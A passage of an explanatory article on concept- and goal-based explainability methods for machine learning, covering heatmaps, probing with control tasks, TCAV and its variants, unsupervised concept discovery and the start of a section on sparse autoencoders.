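# Explaining AI systems through abstract concepts and goals

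## What is an explanation in terms of concepts and goals?

Machine learning systems compute with numbers, but people who ask why a system did something usually want an answer in words. Some methods give such answers in the terms people use about one another. Concept-based methods explain an output using concepts, which are properties that apply to many inputs and that people can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "under threat". Goal-based methods explain a course of action by what an agent is trying to achieve, including its subgoals, the intermediate states or conditions it aims for on the way. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine learning systems understandable to people.

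### A zebra classifier and a maze agent

A neural network can be trained to take a photograph and return a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "zebra". The network consists of layers, and each layer uses adjustable weights to combine the numbers from the layer before, then passes on the result. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights using many labelled photographs, but no definition of a stripe, until the scores mostly favour the right label.

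An engineer could print out all the network's weights, which determine its output exactly, but a reader would learn almost nothing from them. A more common explanation is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the zebra score. If the heatmap highlights the animal's flank, it doesn't show whether the network is responding to the stripes, the colour of the coat or the outline of the body, since all three are there. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the gap between where a network is looking and what it is seeing.

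Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the same gap mathematically. The state of the model lies in a space E_m, whose axes are pixel values and activations. People think in a different space E_h, whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function g: E_m → E_h. If g is linear, a concept such as "striped" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and moving an activation along that direction makes it more like the activations of striped things. Kim and colleagues measured how the zebra score in two standard networks responds to such a move, and found that "striped" was the most important of the textures they tried. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute these directions, also reports that "striped" influences the zebra class.

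Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong, so that a network could come to rely on the picture, the caption or both. They roughly estimated which it relied on from its accuracy on pictures without captions. Fifty online workers then used heatmaps from these networks to rate how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test covered only two heatmap methods and three classes, and the workers did not try the same task with concept scores, so it is better evidence against heatmaps than for concepts.

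The maze agent comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. DoorKey is a small grid maze that researchers use as a test. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the 8-by-8 version, in which the agent starts in one of two rooms. It has to find a key, use it to open a locked door, and walk to a goal tile in the other room. The positions of the key, door, wall and goal change between episodes.

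Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step the agent is in a state (here, the layout of the maze and whether the agent holds the key). It chooses an action, such as turning or picking something up, then receives a reward, which is a number, and arrives in a new state. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the total of the rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

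G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting gives shorter routes to the same reward a higher return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.83 to the return if it arrives at the twentieth step and about 0.68 if it arrives at the fortieth.

The DoorKey maze gives a reward only at the goal tile, not for picking up the key or unlocking the door. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this reward as 1 − 0.9t/t_max, where t is the number of steps taken and t_max the number allowed. Anyone who watches a successful agent will still say that it went for the key to open the door. That subgoal is the observer's description of the route, since the reward doesn't include it. Experimenters can add such subgoals to the reward, as in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), which uses a variant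 of the maze that gives 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for the goal, with small rewards for steps towards the current target and small penalties for steps away from it.

A heatmap of the maze might show that the square with the key strongly affects the agent's choice to turn left. An agent that collects keys would produce that heatmap, and so would an agent that uses the key as a landmark. The explanation "It is fetching the key to open the door" implies much more about how the agent will behave. The agent should take a detour if a wall blocks the direct path to the key, and it should not fetch the key if the door is already open.

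Commitments of this sort allow an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see its effect. An experimenter can open the maze door in advance, or paint out the zebra's stripes. The experimenter can also intervene inside the network. If v is the "striped" direction and a is the activation of some layer, the experimenter can replace a with a + αv, where the number α sets the size of the change, and let the later layers compute from the new value. Researchers call this steering when they do it to change the model's behaviour.

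### Why people look for goals in behaviour

Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, argues that people explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as a stumble, by naming a cause. When they take an act to be deliberate, about 80% of their explanations give reasons, meaning what the person wanted and what the person believed about how to get it. The rest cite some background ("she is friendly") or whatever made the act possible ("she had practised all week"). Malle cites a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which even moving triangles were enough to make people explain behaviour as intentional. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) takes up De Graaf and Malle's argument that, because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will want the agents' behaviour explained in the same framework as human behaviour.

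Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation with self-driving cars in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They showed 54 people short animated clips of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car did. Another 382 people rated the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the raters thought an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. Whether the writers had been thinking of a self-driving car or an ordinary one made no detectable difference. Even when people were asked only to describe the car's actions, 38% of their answers contained purpose words, by a generous list that included "need to" and "have to". But the preference for goals has limits, because answers to a question about what had influenced the car scored as well as answers to a question about its goal. Both scored higher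 than answers about how things could have gone differently.

Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that goals might serve people well because people can use them to predict outcomes even when circumstances change. For example, a driver who intends to get home will still get there by another road if the usual one is closed. A chain of causes describes only the trip that took place.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had built a philosophical account on this predictive power. Dennett asks how an opponent could predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's electrical state. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that every part works as designed. Both would work in principle but are hopeless in practice against a good chess computer. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which one credits the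 machine with certain information and goals and works out the most rational move given both. Dennett considers it a small step from there to call the information beliefs and the goals and subgoals desires. Dennett does not claim that the machine really has beliefs or desires, and someone who prefers to speak of an information store and goal specifications will make the same predictions.

The method depends on the assumption that the machine is well designed for its task, and Dennett grants that predictions fail where the design is weak. This assumption is often false for trained agents. An agent halfway through training may pick up the key and then wander about, and an observer who assumes the agent is rational cannot explain the wandering well.

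A goal can predict a system's behavior well even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses Dennett's example of a chess program's designer who says of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board, yet nothing in the rival program represented early queen moves as an aim. Cummins suggests that the program might consider its pieces in order, from the least valuable up, and score moves by a measure of aggressiveness suited to the middle game. Few opening moves would score well, so the search would keep reaching the queen. Or the early queen moves might depend partly on opponents, who exploit the program's weak tactics in similar ways until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this second case to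 route directions made up of turns and parked cars. A visitor can follow them to the right house even though they don't include the address, but they fail once somebody moves one of the cars.

The maze agent could work in the same way. Its network might contain many local reactions, such as turning towards a key whenever the agent is not carrying one. Together, these could produce the sequence of key, door and goal without any activation that represents opening the door. In ordinary mazes, an observer could not tell such an agent from one that plans. A maze with the door already open might distinguish them, since the planner should leave the key alone and the reacting agent would pick it up. That evidence would be indirect, because an agent that had practised in mazes with open doors could learn to leave the key alone without planning. "It went for the key to open the door" could therefore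 be either a summary of behaviour, which can be accurate whatever the mechanism, or a claim about what the network represents.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes how the model reaches its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two, and describe the harm this can do. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

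Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not have needed the explanation. For example, the people surveyed by Gyevnar and colleagues rated some explanations much higher than others, even though the blue cars were animations with no driving system that an explanation could match.

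Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. For example, Kim and colleagues made images that looked like random noise but that a network labeled as zebras. The pattern of concept scores for these images differed from that for real zebras, so an explanation in terms of stripes that fits ordinary photographs may not fit the noise images. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than look for a single counterexample to refute it.

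Some methods try to make explanations faithful by building a model that is interpretable by design. A post hoc explanation, by contrast, comes after training and leaves the model unchanged, which suits people who already have a working model. A classifier that is interpretable by design can have a layer that must predict named concepts before the network gives its answer. For agents, Saulières lists policies expressed as rules or decision trees, and hierarchical policies, which assemble behaviour from reusable courses of action. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "interpretable by design" as a claim that still needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives each word a weight. Researchers had regarded those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

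Explanations also differ in scope. "It turned left because the key lay to the left" is a local explanation because it covers one action, while "It fetches the key, unlocks the door and heads for the goal" is global because it covers the whole policy. A heatmap is local, so somebody who wants to know how a model recognizes zebras in general has to form an impression from many heatmaps. Kim and colleagues compute a single number for an entire class, partly because local explanations of two pictures from the same class can contradict each other. However, a global explanation may hold for most pictures of zebras and fail for a particular one.

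### Three ways to test an explanation

The easiest check compares an explanation with the model's outputs. Suppose someone explains the maze agent with the rule that it goes to the key if it doesn't have it, to the door if it has the key and the door is locked, and otherwise to the goal. An experimenter can run the rule alongside the agent and count how often the two choose the same action, a score called fidelity. A low score can expose a bad explanation, as can simple sanity checks, such as whether a heatmap changes when the network's weights are randomized. But a high score doesn't show that the agent reasons by the rule unless we assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without defending it, and Cummins's chess program is a reason to doubt it.

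To test an explanation against the internal computation, an experimenter has to find the part of an activation that is thought to represent "striped" or "fetch the key", change it, and observe the output. If deleting the "striped" direction doesn't change the zebra score, then either the score does not depend on stripes or the network also represents them somewhere else. A correct explanation should also predict how the output will change. For example, pushing the maze agent's activations towards "the door is open" should make it skip the key.

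The remaining test is whether an explanation helps people predict the model. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people see an input and an explanation, without access to the model, and say what the model will do. Helping people predict the model is useful in itself, but a goal can pass this test without being represented anywhere in the network. Better performance on a task people do with the model's help is even weaker evidence of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, reject the others and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

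## Does a model use a concept that people have named?

Someone who says that a network recognised a zebra by its stripes is claiming that the network's activations contain information about stripes and that the zebra score depends on that information. Researchers usually test the first claim with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations.

### What a probe can find

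To probe for stripes, an experimenter runs labelled pictures through the trained network, records one layer's activation for each picture, and trains a new classifier, called a probe, to predict "striped" or "not striped" from the activation alone. The network does not change. If the probe does well on new pictures, the layer contains enough information to tell striped things from other things. Researchers probe many kinds of model this way, including the chess program AlphaZero.

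The result depends on the probe as well as the network. If an activation preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to read the word's part of speech from that vector. They then made a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a preposition, for example. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can only learn them by working out which word it has been given and memorising the label. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two accuracies:

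selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang obtained these results on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could also learn most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

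Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The higher accuracy may therefore not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and that the probe partly predicts the part of speech from the word.

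But accuracy on the control task doesn't depend on the probe alone if activations differ in how easily a probe can identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem. Its new probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

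Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes them in its survey of interpretability methods, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to test its probes. These probes take an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether patching it into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

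Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. One layer of a network trained on wildlife photographs might encode whether an animal is standing on grass or sand, even if later layers don't use this to compute the zebra score. A probe would still detect the grass, because its accuracy depends only on the layer it reads.

### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

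Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is the method that Kim and colleagues used to rank textures for the zebra class. It takes the direction that a linear probe has found and measures how the class score responds to it. Poeta and colleagues call the resulting type of explanation a class-concept relationship. For stripes and zebras, the steps are:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues got useful results for one class with only 30 pictures per concept. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its labels.
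2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Its length is set to 1.
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activation. The gradient lists how fast the score would rise if each number in the activation increased. Its dot product with the CAV, S(x) = gradient · v, is how fast the score would rise if the activation moved in the striped direction.
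5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive:

   TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

6. Repeat the procedure with other random photographs, and test whether the score differs reliably from what a meaningless direction would give.

Suppose that the layer has only two numbers, that the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and that there are five zebra photographs:

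| Gradient | Dot product with the CAV | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 |
| (0, 2) | 0 + 1.6 | 1.6 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |

Three of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5. The score depends only on the signs of the values, so 0.6 counts as much as 2.0. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the values instead, which would give 0.7 here.

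The significance test is necessary because a linear classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of pictures, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 CAVs for a concept, each with different random photographs, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores in each layer with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures. In Kim and colleagues' zebra experiments, the t-test eliminated a layer in which "dotted" had scored high. But with 500 runs, even a very small difference from 0.5 can be significant.

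### The first experiments

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on the four networks from their heatmap study, which were trained on captioned pictures. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions gave some independent evidence of how much it relied on the captions.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture by this measure, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too. This is good evidence that the scores can track what a network relies on. But a picture and a caption are much easier to tell apart than two textures, or two medical signs in the same eye.

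Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm had a fairly high score, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. In line with this, the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

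The grade 4 result mainly shows that the explanation was plausible to a doctor. The grade 1 result is stronger evidence of faithfulness, because the scores fitted an error the model made. A more direct test would have been to remove the aneurysms from the images and see whether the error went away.

### Layers, overlapping concepts and position

Later work found several ways a TCAV score can mislead even when the probe is accurate. To study them, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. They chose which concepts defined each class, so they knew what an accurate network had to use.

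Whether a model appears to use a concept can depend on the layer tested. In one Elements network, the shape "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although probes could read shapes from every layer with more than 93% accuracy. In a standard photograph classifier, "striped" appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

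Nicolson and colleagues used a consistency score to measure how often this happens. The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of a concept's influence and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for the photograph classifier, but 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% for the photographs were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. They also proved that two CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect only if the function between the layers is very unusual: a linear map plus a function that repeats with the CAV as its period. They suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept, and they recommend computing CAVs for several layers.

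*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the CAVs from all layers into one vector and translating it back into each layer. In one network, this reduced the standard deviation across layers of the scores for "dotted" and the zebra class from 0.218 to 0.019. But the training procedure penalises differences between the layers' scores, so the smaller spread doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate. If the layers do represent different aspects of a concept, the method may hide a real difference.

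Concepts can also overlap. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. A network trained on it seemed to rely on red to recognise striped triangles, a class that has nothing to do with colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not use red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions, which can make a network that uses only one of the concepts seem to use both. In the two-number example, if "triangle" is the direction (0, 1) and "red" is (0.6, 0.8), an image with the gradient (0, 2) has a value of 1.6 for "red", even though the network's output depends only on the triangle direction.

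The significance test does little to guard against this, because the overlap is much the same in every run. Kim and colleagues had expected related concepts to overlap and suggested relative CAVs, for which the classifier separates striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. This helps only if the experimenter already suspects which concepts overlap.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. If the example pictures have stripes only on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used such CAVs to test whether a network treated stripes on the left and right differently. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the CAV for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. This correctly showed that the network distinguished the two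 positions.

These problems occurred together when Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested concepts that dermatologists had labelled. The classifiers behind the medical CAVs were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison images were random skin images, and 60–75% accurate when experts had marked the comparison images as lacking the feature. The TCAV scores looked sensible, since irregular features counted towards malignancy and many scores agreed across layers. But with the expert-marked images, the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because they shared the same comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. A doctor who checked the scores only against medical knowledge would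 have accepted them, which is a reason to give little weight to the grade 4 result for retinopathy.

### Unstable scores and α-TCAV

A CAV depends as much on the comparison images as on the concept images. One common way to compute it is to subtract the average activation of the comparison images from the average activation of the concept images. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different image sets for the same concept gave quite different CAVs.

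In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) describe the choice of comparison images as rather arbitrary and show how much an adversary could gain by manipulating the CAV. Their attack, which they present as a worst case, searches for a vector that makes S(x) positive or negative for as many images of a chosen class as possible, pushing the TCAV score towards 1 or 0. An earlier attack, which He and colleagues tried, slightly alters the concept images so that their activations resemble those of another concept. By making "dotted" pictures resemble "striped" ones in one layer, they raised the score of "dotted" for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96. With He and colleagues' combined vector, the score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49 in that layer, but its average over all layers rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

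TCAV scores also vary without an adversary. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, an analyst might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next just because the random photographs changed. They proved that the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, text and tables. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling, even as more examples made the CAV more precise.

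This happens because the score depends only on the signs of the values. Suppose that different random photographs had turned the CAV in the two-number example by 14 degrees, to about (0.38, 0.92). The fourth value would change from −0.2 to about 0.08, and the TCAV score would rise from 3/5 to 4/5, although none of the five values would change by much more than 0.3.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, analyse this with a simple model. For a fixed image, they treat S(x) as normally distributed around the concept's true influence μ, with variance σ²/N. The probability of a positive sign is then

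P(S(x) > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. If μ is positive, the probability approaches 1 as N grows. If μ is zero, it remains 1/2 however many photographs the analyst adds, so the image's vote is always a coin flip.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the photographs among several runs and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues did. The variance falls roughly as 1/s with s runs. But each CAV then comes from fewer photographs, which pulls the average towards 1/2. For example, if √N · μ/σ = 2, a CAV from all the photographs gives the right sign about 98% of the time, while one from a fifth of them does so about 81% of the time.

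α-TCAV uses all the photographs for a single CAV and replaces the count of signs with a smooth score:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α · S(x)) over the images of the class

A strongly positive value still counts as almost 1 and a strongly negative one as almost 0, but a value near zero counts as about 1/2. With α = 1, the five values in the example become 0.73, 0.31, 0.95, 0.42 and 0.98, which average 0.68. Turning the CAV by 14 degrees lowers this average only to 0.67, but raises the ordinary score from 0.6 to 0.8.

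The number α sets how sharply the score separates positive from negative values. A very large α reproduces ordinary TCAV, and an α near zero gives every image a score close to 1/2. Schnoor and colleagues derive two useful settings between these extremes. With α = √N/σ, each image's score is the probability that the concept's true influence on it is positive, assuming positive and negative influence were equally likely beforehand. With α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, the score has the same average as s separate runs and no larger variance. Because the noise differs between images, Schnoor and colleagues estimate it for each one.

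They tested the method on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 newly drawn CAVs for each setting. Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable method. The smooth scores ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the older methods did, so the change mostly affects how much an analyst can trust a single score, especially one near 1/2.

Smoothing cannot correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. In the bird photographs, some attributes were much more common in certain species, so an attribute's CAV could partly represent the species. When Schnoor and colleagues computed reference CAVs that gave each species equal weight, the share of images with a positive influence sometimes changed considerably. An analyst who used only the original CAVs could therefore get a stable attribute score that partly measured the network's response to the species.

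## Can concepts be found without naming them first?

TCAV only scores concepts that somebody has collected pictures of. Suppose a zebra classifier relies partly on the dry grass behind the animal. If an analyst tests stripes, spots and hooves but not grass, every score may be correct, but the explanation will leave out grass and the analyst can't tell from the scores that anything is missing.

A model may also use a pattern that people have no word for. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment by Been Kim, one of the developers of TCAV. Chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero by solving puzzles instead of reading explanations, and they got better at the puzzles. Their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind the program's moves, though it is hard to say how fully. A list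 of familiar chess concepts might have missed these ideas.

Several methods therefore first search a model's activations for recurring patterns, which a person or another model then tries to name.

### Clusters of image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts by grouping similar pieces of photographs. ACE takes pictures of one class, such as zebras, and cuts each into segments of several sizes, so a segment may contain a patch of coat, a leg or most of an animal. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network and records the activation at one layer. A clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activations. After discarding outliers, ACE uses each cluster as the example pictures for one concept and computes that concept's TCAV score.

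For basketball pictures, the players' jerseys turned out to be more important to the network than the ball. Someone listing basketball concepts could easily have left jerseys out.

ACE can only find concepts that are visible within a single segment, so it will miss a relation between distant parts of a picture, such as a rider sitting above a horse. An isolated segment enlarged to full size also looks unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so the activation it produces may be unusual. ACE also puts each segment in a single cluster, although a striped leg is an example of both stripes and legs.

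### Completeness

A set of clusters doesn't come with any indication of what is missing from it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring this by asking how well the concepts alone can recover the network's predictions. Their method reduces each activation to a few concept scores, which are its dot products with the concept directions. It then trains a small function to rebuild a full activation from those scores and passes the result through the network's remaining layers. The completeness of the set is

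completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy. If a network reaches 90% and its concepts allow 74%, the concepts have a completeness of (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8.

High completeness doesn't make concepts recognisable. Yeh and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the most complete directions are those of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. These directions often mean nothing to people, so the method also rewards directions that respond strongly to a group of similar image patches.

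To divide the credit among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from game theory, and call the result ConceptSHAP. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time and noting how much each raises the completeness. The amount depends on the order, so a concept's ConceptSHAP score is its average contribution over all possible orders. Suppose a zebra explanation has two concepts:

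| Concepts included | Completeness |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Stripes | 0.6 |
| Mane | 0.5 |
| Stripes and mane | 0.9 |

Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.4 if they come after the mane, so their score is the average, 0.5. The mane adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after the stripes, so its score is 0.4. The two scores sum to 0.9, the completeness of the whole set.

High completeness, like a probe's high accuracy, doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. If zebras almost always stand on dry grass, a "grass" direction may recover many of the network's zebra predictions even if the network ignores the background.

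### Concepts as parts that add up

Clustering puts each segment in one group, but most pictures contain several concepts at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows for this by treating an activation as a sum of parts. Put the activations of n pictures into a matrix A, with one row per picture and one column for each of the p numbers in an activation. NMF looks for two smaller matrices such that

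A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

Each of the r columns of W is a concept direction, and U contains the strength of each concept in each picture. For example, if the concept directions are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the activation (2, 5, 1) is twice the first plus the second. Because negative numbers are not allowed, concepts can add up but cannot cancel out, which suits visible parts such as ears and whiskers.

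Two well-known methods use this factorisation. One is ICE, short for "invertible concept-based explanations" (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2021). It is called invertible because an analyst can multiply U and W to approximate the original activations, feed the result into the rest of the network and check whether the prediction changes. The other, CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023), factorises the activations of image crops. It estimates each concept's importance by randomly weakening concepts and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the output that concept accounts for. When a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT can take the crops that show it most strongly and factorise their activations at an earlier layer, which may separate its components.

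In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) used 500 classes of photographs to compare these methods with their own method, LAD, and with FACE, a variant that also penalises the factorisation when it changes the network's predictions. Agreement is how often the prediction stayed the same when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. The insertion score is high if adding the top-ranked concepts quickly restores the network's performance, and the deletion score is high if removing them quickly damages it.

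| Method | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |

ICE preserved nearly every prediction but did badly on deletion. A factorisation can therefore keep the information needed for the network's predictions and still rank the wrong concepts highest, or spread the important information across too many concepts.

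ICE, CRAFT and FACE also find concepts without names, and these can be hard to name. Akash and colleagues found that a single concept for electric guitars could highlight the body in one picture and the fretboard in another. LAD avoids this by fixing the names in advance. A language model proposes 25 concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, then rates how strongly each region shows each concept. These ratings replace U, so LAD learns only W. To explain a new picture, LAD computes the concept strengths from the network's own activation, so a concept that CLIP detects but the network doesn't use should get little weight.

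LAD can't discover a concept that the language model didn't propose, which brings back part of the original problem. FACE doesn't have this limit, which may explain its higher deletion score. Akash and colleagues point out that FACE can pick up any direction that matters to the decision, whether or not people can interpret it.

All these methods assume that one concept is one direction. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) dropped that assumption in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery*, or MCD. There, a concept is a subspace, which several directions span together. A dog's snout might need more than one direction because it looks so different from the front and from the side. MCD finds groups of activations that lie close to a common subspace, then splits every activation into one piece for each concept and a remainder:

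a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ + a_rest

If a class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a, the score splits in the same way, and its pieces add up to the exact score (apart from a constant). The remainder's share measures how much of the score the concepts don't explain. MCD therefore measures this gap for each picture, whereas the completeness measure of Yeh and colleagues is an average over many pictures. But a subspace is harder to describe than a direction, because pictures that share a concept can differ along several directions within the subspace.

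### Sparse autoencoders

Language models must handle far more concepts than a zebra classifier. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute an activation for each token in every layer. Each neuron contributes one number to an activation. Individual neurons often don't correspond to single concepts, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) give the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. They conclude that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study.

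The leading explanation was superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it as a network representing more features than it has neurons, using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more of these directions than it has dimensions. If few features are present at once, they will rarely interfere much with each other.

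A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, it assumes that a network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap, and tries to give each one its own place in a much longer list of numbers. An encoder turns the activation a into this list, f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of a:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

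â = W_dec f + b_dec

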